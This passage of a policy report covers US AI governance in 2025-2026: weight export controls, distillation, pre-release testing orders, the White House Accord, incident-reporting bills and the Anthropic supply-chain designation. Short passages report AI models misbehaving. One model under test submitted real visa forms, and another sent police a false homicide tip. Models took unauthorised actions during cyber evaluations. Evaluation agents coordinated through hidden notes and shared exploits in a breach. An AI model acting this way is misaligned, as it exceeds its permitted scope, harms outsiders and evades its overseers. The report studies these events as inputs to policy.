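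The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that "reasoning" systems gain ability from the latter, so a threshold based on training may miss capable models. More efficient training has a similar effect because it lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

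An exporter needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. Under the text AGORA archives as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those places could also receive weights without a licence in most other countries if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. For example, an American company could have kept its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company that wanted a copy would have faced a presumption of denial.

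The security standards required dedicated storage devices, background checks on staff and limits on how fast data could leave the system. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions. A company from the United States or a listed ally did not need a deemed-export licence to let permanent regular employees of any nationality work with the weights.

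The rule also applied to foreign models. If a French laboratory trained a sufficiently large closed model on controlled American chips, it would have needed a licence from BIS to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that developers abroad would know about it or submit to it.

### The exemption for published weights

4E091 did not cover weights that anyone could download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* traces this to the EAR's general exclusion of published software and technology. It was also a policy choice, which Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes to the government's assessment at the time of the risks and benefits of open-weight models. As a result, a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could apparently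 have posted them online for everyone.

Published models also affected the threshold for closed ones. 4E091 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If a Chinese company had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, an American closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been controlled. The exclusion made sense because anybody could already download the same ability, but it also allowed foreign developers to loosen the American control by publishing better models.

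A model built on published weights also stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of this moving threshold, whichever was higher.

### How the government withdrew the rule

Accounts of when the rule ended differ because the government stopped enforcing it long before repealing it. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to the web version of the release, the department "announced" a rescission, but the PDF version uses the word "initiated".

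In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued in May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO in January that it had only begun to rescind the rule and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

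The Harvard Law Review essay that dates the rescission to May 2025 therefore treats the announcement as the repeal. A July 2026 Mondaq article stated that the government had never rescinded the rule, which was correct at the time, and warned that Commerce could resume enforcing the weights control without notice. BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

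The repeal came with the data-centre rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight confirm that it removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign models. Commerce would now have to write a new rule to impose a general control on weights, although it could again put the rule into effect before taking comments. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China contains a narrower restriction. According to Mondaq's article, it requires cloud companies that receive the chips to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them.

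### The ENFORCE Act

Lawyers had doubted that BIS could control AI models. The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, and weights do not clearly belong to any of these categories. *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) argued that BIS's authority was unclear because a neural network, unlike traditional software, gets its abilities from a giant list of numbers. The lawyers Johnson, Galan and colleagues wrote that without the bill, BIS "arguably lacks the authority to regulate AI systems".

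BIS classified weights as technology in 4E091. The EAR define technology broadly as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Weights are necessary to use a model, but the control list had no separate entry for the model, so an exporter could have argued that the weights were the product rather than information about one.

The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have settled the matter by amending the Export Control Reform Act to expressly let BIS require licences for exports of "covered" AI systems. BIS could also have required Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence before helping to develop, operate or maintain such a system. The bill would not have imposed any controls itself.

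Its definition of a covered system depended on what the system could do. An interim definition included systems that could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable offensive cyber operations, or evade human oversight. BIS would then have written a final definition in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. This approach fits the danger better than a count of operations, but someone must find out what each model can do, and BIS's testing powers are weak.

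Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, so BIS relied on the existing statute. BIS never enforced the weights control, so no court could decide in a penalty case whether the statute was sufficient. The is-informed letter to Anthropic in June 2026 renewed the doubts about authority.

### Why an order comes too late for open models

If the government orders a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer can take down only its own copy. Everyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Officials would have to find the holders, many of them abroad, and order each one to delete their copies, and they could never be sure they had found every copy.

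The most popular open models have spread too widely for that. According to Mondaq's article, developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by mid-2026. That figure probably includes many repeat downloads, but Qwen was also the base for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An order that named Qwen might miss a derivative with the same abilities but a different name.

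The US government also has little power over the developer of a Chinese model. It could try to stop American cloud companies from hosting the model, which would make the model less convenient to use in the United States but would not affect a hostile military that runs it on its own computers.

How much this weakens American controls depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Mondaq's article reports two 2026 estimates from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. In May, CAISI found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged another Chinese open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

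Two estimates of different models are too few to establish a trend. The gap may also vary by skill. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard on 16 July, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights within two weeks.

If a gap of six to eight months also holds for dangerous abilities, an order against an American closed model would delay access to them by about that long, but would not keep them from a hostile state permanently. The delay could still be valuable, for example if software companies use it to repair the flaws a model can exploit. To prevent the spread of an open model's weights, a government has to act before the developer publishes them.

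### Answers that count as arms data

A foreign user can also obtain controlled information from a closed model by asking for it. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for weapons, cover "technical data" needed to design, produce or operate a defence article. The definition depends on what the information is for and makes no exception for machine-generated text. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers can therefore be subject to ITAR, and to the EAR if they contain controlled dual-use technology.

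The article describes a test by Law Reform Institute researchers and an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

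The test shows that such answers are possible but not how often they occur. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct. The institute and its expert, not the State Department, made the legal judgement. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because the institute withheld the categories it tested to avoid helping anyone evade the rules.

If a user in China obtains an export-controlled answer from a model, someone has to be legally responsible for exporting it. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The user in China receives the answer, so they cannot be the exporter. The article concludes that the best candidate is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability for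 export violations does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

This argument applies even if providing access to a hosted model is only a service and not an export, because a particular answer may still contain technology that the company has transmitted abroad. The argument is weaker on control, because an AI company usually has not seen an answer before the user does, whereas an engineer who emails a drawing knows what is in it. The State Department and BIS had issued no authoritative guidance on the question when the article appeared.

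Both the EAR and ITAR exclude public information, so a company might argue that its model only repeats such information, which will often be true. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication. ITAR's exclusion is also narrower than the EAR's, since it covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries.

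Compliance would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document contains controlled information, and whether it can legally be shared also depends on who receives it. A transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A chatbot would have to make these decisions in seconds, for a user who may be lying about nationality and location. Blocking every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and similar fields would reduce the risk, but it would also make the model useless to many legitimate engineers and researchers.

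The article therefore recommends strict requirements for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, taking into account whether foreign models give the same answers. That seems more workable than requiring developers to block every controlled answer. Models that companies use internally may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, and an answer to a foreign employee in California could be a deemed export. For these models, the article recommends methods defence contractors already use, including access logs, staff screening and regular audits.

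### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and each answer may be harmless by itself.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

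The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stopping distillation could widen the gap that CAISI measured if the official is right, but Chinese companies would keep much of their progress if it is only one factor among several.

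One provision of the Diffusion Rule bears on distillation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a Chinese company spent 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and used a closed American model's answers for a fifth of the training. If the American model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the Chinese model's total would have been at least 2.5 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold.

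Even so, the rule would have done little about the leading Chinese models. It could have brought the copied model under American jurisdiction if the company had trained it on controlled chips, but publishing the weights would have removed it from that jurisdiction. The rule also restricted transfers of the finished weights, not the questions and answers used to make them. Its guidelines expressly allowed approved foreign data centres to offer access to hosted models.

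After the repeal, the American companies have the most direct remedy: they can close the accounts of customers who break their terms. But a customer can return under another name or go through an intermediary. The government could add the accused companies to the Entity List, which would restrict their purchases of American chips and software. A listing would stop those companies from querying American models only if the models' answers count as items under the EAR, and most answers about mathematics or programming would not contain listed technology.

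An is-informed letter could instead require an American developer to get a licence before serving particular Chinese companies, but BIS would still have to show that the EAR cover the service. IEEPA suits this kind of foreign threat better, although the companies could invoke its exemption for informational materials. Either measure would be hard to enforce against customers who use false names.

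## Reporting duties and government testing before release

Officials learn little from export controls about what a new model can do. To find out before release, the government needs the developer to report on the model or let experts test it. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report, and President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that sought early access to the models themselves, but companies could choose whether to take part.

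### The 2023 duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order also covered privacy and discrimination, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarises, but its main compulsory provision for developers used the DPA's power to gather information. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure BIS later used in its control on weights. The threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

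Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The order covered a cluster in a single data centre if its machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H200 chips can do that with 8-bit numbers. Running at full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training is slower, but officials would still have known who could, within weeks, train a model above the threshold.

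The order required developers to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of their own safety tests. It gave officials no right to run tests themselves or to stop a release.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Companies would have reported every quarter on current activities and those planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold and raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"*, 2025).

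Critics had questioned whether the DPA could support such a duty at all. Ball and Frazier (2026) made this objection in *Kicking the Tires*, when the Trump administration was considering its own compulsory review. The act exists to secure supplies for defence, and even its power to gather information usually serves to find weak points in supply chains. Neither purpose resembles deciding whether a product is safe to release, and they conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act.

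Their objection is stronger against compulsory testing than against the 2023 reports. A questionnaire about clusters and training runs is fairly close to the industrial surveys that Commerce already conducts under the act, but a working model is much harder to treat as a business record. The DPA also does not let officials forbid a release because of what they read in a report, so if the Biden order had survived, the government could have learned of a dangerous model without gaining any power from the order to act.

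### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration returned to the subject because of cyberattacks. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a task that would take a person about 20 hours.

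Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and the final text cut this to 30 days. A former counsel to the vice president called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

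1. The government develops a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and sets a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would be covered.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
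4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer than a month. Defenders are meant to use the head start to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. The order separately mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who might receive covered models.

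The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Classifying the benchmark has a clear security benefit, since an adversary who saw the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. However, Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that security staff at companies running critical infrastructure will not see the results either. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

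Order 14110 invoked the DPA to impose a duty on developers, but Order 14409 imposes no such duty and invokes no particular statute. Its section on frontier models also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later to issue an export order against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to 30 days if a review lasted 45.

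### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The process was first tried before officials had finished designing it. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was postponing the full release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request and would at first give access only to a small group of vetted partners. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and had given it details of the partners.

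It is unclear who made the final choice of partners. OpenAI's public statement is consistent with the company choosing its own customers and then informing the government. But Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, reported on a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer. Altman also wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". If the memo was accurate, officials were using the main power of a licensing agency three weeks after an order that disclaimed licensing.

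Order 14409 did not require OpenAI to agree. The company called the delay a short-term step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks" and warned against making it permanent. But it had reasons to cooperate. Two weeks earlier, the export order had shown what the government could do to a competitor, and OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The sources do not establish that either fact determined OpenAI's decision, but the circumstances gave the request more weight than its legal status suggests.

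### The framework the White House did not publish

On 4 August, the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who were briefed.

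The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. Officials had not clearly defined either condition, according to one person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and several officials from different parts of the administration review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The company's own employees would have limited access to it, an unusual restriction on internal use.

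Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers a burden, but some developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Testing before release also matters most for open-weight models, because the government cannot recall weights once they are published.

The secrecy has drawn objections from groups that otherwise disagree about regulation. In a letter of 9 September, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Adam Thierer, who works on technology and innovation policy at the R Street Institute, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also considers it the functional equivalent of licensing, without explicit authority from Congress.

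That description fits the GPT-5.6 episode better than it fits the order's text. Order 14409 does not let the government punish an unlicensed release, as a true licensing law would. But a licensing law would normally also require the government to publish its criteria, explain refusals and allow appeals. A developer in the voluntary process has none of these protections. If officials ask it to wait, a judge may have no formal decision to review.

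### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump, who now prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and assign a committee of independent directors to oversee the whole arrangement.

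Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they do not appear to be legally binding. The signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that falsely claimed in public to have been audited might be sued for deceiving customers or investors. That suit would be over the false claim, so a company that openly abandoned the Accord would be harder to penalize.

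The Accord also exposes its signatories to antitrust risk, because they promised to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating the pace of development. Signing a pledge at the White House does not by itself qualify the signatories for the DPA's antitrust defence.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that the administration had given the group no stated role in enforcing the Accord. Its members, notably FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, hold powers through their other jobs, but a presidential announcement cannot give a task force the power to issue subpoenas or impose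 fines.

The Force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. The minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The Accord requires each auditor to report to the company's directors, but does not require anyone to send the findings to the government.

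Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, has acknowledged the weakness of relying on companies' own reports. He suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The Accord does not give the government the legal power it would need to verify compliance if a company refused.

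### The October incidents

The Force's first test came within days. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, but the department processed none of them. In July, another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

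The Force responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that it would not tolerate late reports. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* cites Axios's observation that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Clayton later called the government "the cop on the beat", but the Force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

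In mid-October, the NSA and two civilian agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices for such cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that their central term, "control incident", means an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the attacker is then the cause.

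The agencies also ask companies to share near-misses, keep logs that cannot be secretly altered, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. These are sensible instructions for investigating the visa case, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

### What CAISI can do

CAISI, part of NIST, is the government's main civilian testing body for AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it from the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Congress has not set its staff, budget or duties by law, so a later secretary could shrink it or change its task. A bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would establish it in law.

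CAISI depends on developers' consent for access to closed models. Ball and Frazier report that the leading companies already provide it, and some evidence suggests that the arrangement is useful. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Because both CAISI and OpenAI wanted the vulnerabilities fixed and the repair was quick, this case does not show how a company would respond to a finding that meant months of delay.

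CAISI needed less cooperation to produce its 2026 estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, since anyone can run an open model, but the estimates came too late to affect the models' release.

Order 14409 gave CAISI no role of its own. The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, is consulted on the design of the process, while the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The NSA has more expertise in cyberattacks and can handle secret evidence. But Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors a rival scheme, argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

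Whoever does the testing needs secure facilities as well as experts. Nolan reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. A law that required companies to hand models over to an agency without good containment could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

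### Two designs for compulsory incident reports

Testing before release will miss some dangers, so several proposals would require companies to report any they discover later. The proposals differ mainly in how they define an incident and in what the government may do after receiving a report.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a system, arguing, with evidence, that it poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person used the model to break into a company's network, the developer would have to report it immediately, and no later than 24 hours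 after discovering it, even if the intruder did no damage.

The agency could then help contain the harm, examine the system and look for the cause. It could also require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, including those without an incident. Ortega takes these powers from American regulation of nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where an accident at one site or in one aircraft can lead to changes across an industry.

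The definition adapts to each model, so nobody has to list every possible accident in advance. It also gives the developer some control over what it must report, because a vague claim is harder to weaken than a precise one. An agency would probably need the power to reject a poor case. Ortega's regime covers only publicly deployed systems, although the paper notes that companies could also write such cases for internal use. As proposed, the regime would not have covered the visa applications, because they came from a model under test.

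The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which AI models could pose significant risks. Developers of those models would then have to report certain events and discoveries. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in June 2026. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remained in July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

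| | Ortega's proposal | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Listed behaviour, thefts of weights, dangerous capabilities and near-misses |
| Models covered | Frontier models in public use | Models that Commerce designates, released or not |
| Company's deadline | 24 hours after discovery | Seven days after it knows or reasonably believes the event occurred |
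| Powers after a report | Examine the system; require safeguards across the industry | Demand records and testimony; fine companies that break the reporting rules |

The bill would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any other report. Commerce would also have to require faster reports from companies in urgent cases, but the bill sets no deadline for them. If Commerce set no shorter limit, Congress could learn of an emergency nine days after the developer did.

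Both proposals count the reporting deadline from when the company discovers an incident, which would have helped the Philadelphia police very little. The model sent its false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police found out in early October. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have shortened the two months before detection. To do that, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

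The bill has a similar gap for dangerous capabilities. A developer that knows or reasonably believes its model could help someone make a biological weapon must report this. But the bill does not require developers to test for that ability, so a developer that avoids testing may have nothing to report.

The bill requires companies to report a near-miss when a serious event was reasonably likely and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to their safeguards, for example because the user lacked the skill to finish an attack. Companies need not report it if their safeguards worked. This limits the number of reports but also deprives officials of evidence about which safeguards succeed.

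A developer that withheld a report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation. The bill would bar courts and agencies from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Governments also could not use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. These protections are meant to encourage candour because, as Hoefer explains, the most useful report describes what failed and when engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants.

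An exception to this protection would let agencies use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department might therefore argue that a report could support an emergency export order, while the company would call such an order regulation. The bill leaves this conflict to the courts. It also gives Commerce no power of its own to make a developer repair or withdraw a model.

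### Where voluntary testing falls short

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is decent evidence that voluntary access can work. Leading developers gave models to CAISI, OpenAI delayed a major release, and Anthropic reported its own incidents to the government. Ball and Frazier expected companies to cooperate, because none would want to have avoided a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. They proposed two or three weeks of testing by CAISI, after which CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. This could reduce the harm from a dangerous model even if the government had no power to block its release.

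The incentive to cooperate voluntarily is strongest for large companies that care about their reputation in Washington. It is weaker for a developer that expects a bad result or cannot risk falling a month behind a competitor, and it has little effect on foreign laboratories. These are the cases in which a power to compel cooperation would matter, and the record of cooperative companies provides little evidence about them.

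The August framework's timing is also a problem, because companies submit models shortly before launch and some of the worst incidents of 2026 began much earlier. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face to agents that had been evaluating an unreleased model in early May. The agents struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, where they eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A 30-day review before release would have started too late to prevent this. With reports on training runs, of the kind Order 14110 required, officials could at least have learned that such a model was coming. They could not have predicted the agents' behavior from the number of operations used in training.

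A power to compel testing would fill these gaps only if officials could also act on the results. Under Order 14409, a developer may release a model on day 31 even if the government concluded on day 30 that it is dangerous. To stop the release, officials would have to persuade the company or find another statute, as they did with the export order against Anthropic. Several bills before Congress would make evaluation compulsory and let the government block a release. Such a law could also protect developers better than the present arrangement by setting the length of a review and giving them a decision they could challenge.

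## Excluding an AI supplier on national security grounds

The government can refuse to use a model even when it has no power to stop the model's release. Usually it buys from another company instead. Two procurement statutes also let officials bar a supplier from certain government work as a "supply-chain risk". In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used both statutes against Anthropic after the company insisted on limits to what the military could do with its model Claude. One court has since struck down one of the designations, and another court has upheld the other.

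### The dispute over military use

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for this work eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

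That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He did not carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the act allows it.

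Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company received the formal designations, one under each statute, on 4 March.

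### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed the older statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, including those used for intelligence, weapons and command of forces, when there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

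The newer statute, Section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Other executive agencies can use it as well as the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it covers risks from "any person", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older statute has "otherwise subvert".

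Neither statute supports the boycott that Hegseth announced. Suppose a contractor uses Claude to write software for a Pentagon logistics system and also to plan advertising for a hotel chain. The contract clauses that implement FASCSA may require the contractor to find and report its use of Claude in the logistics work, and to stop if the Pentagon directs it to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says it is unclear whether the designation covers internal administration, so lawyers will have to assess that case by case. The hotel work falls outside the designation, but Hegseth's announcement would have ended the use of Claude there too. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such an order.

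It is less clear when contractors must start removing Claude. Mondaq's article advises that contractors need not remove Anthropic products or certify that they have done so until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* more cautiously advises defence contractors to treat the order as already an active requirement.

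Customers reacted long before these details were settled. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

### Two lawsuits

FASCSA cases go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March.

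| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final words of the list of acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Designation suspended, 26 March | Suspension refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
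| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; request for rehearing pending |

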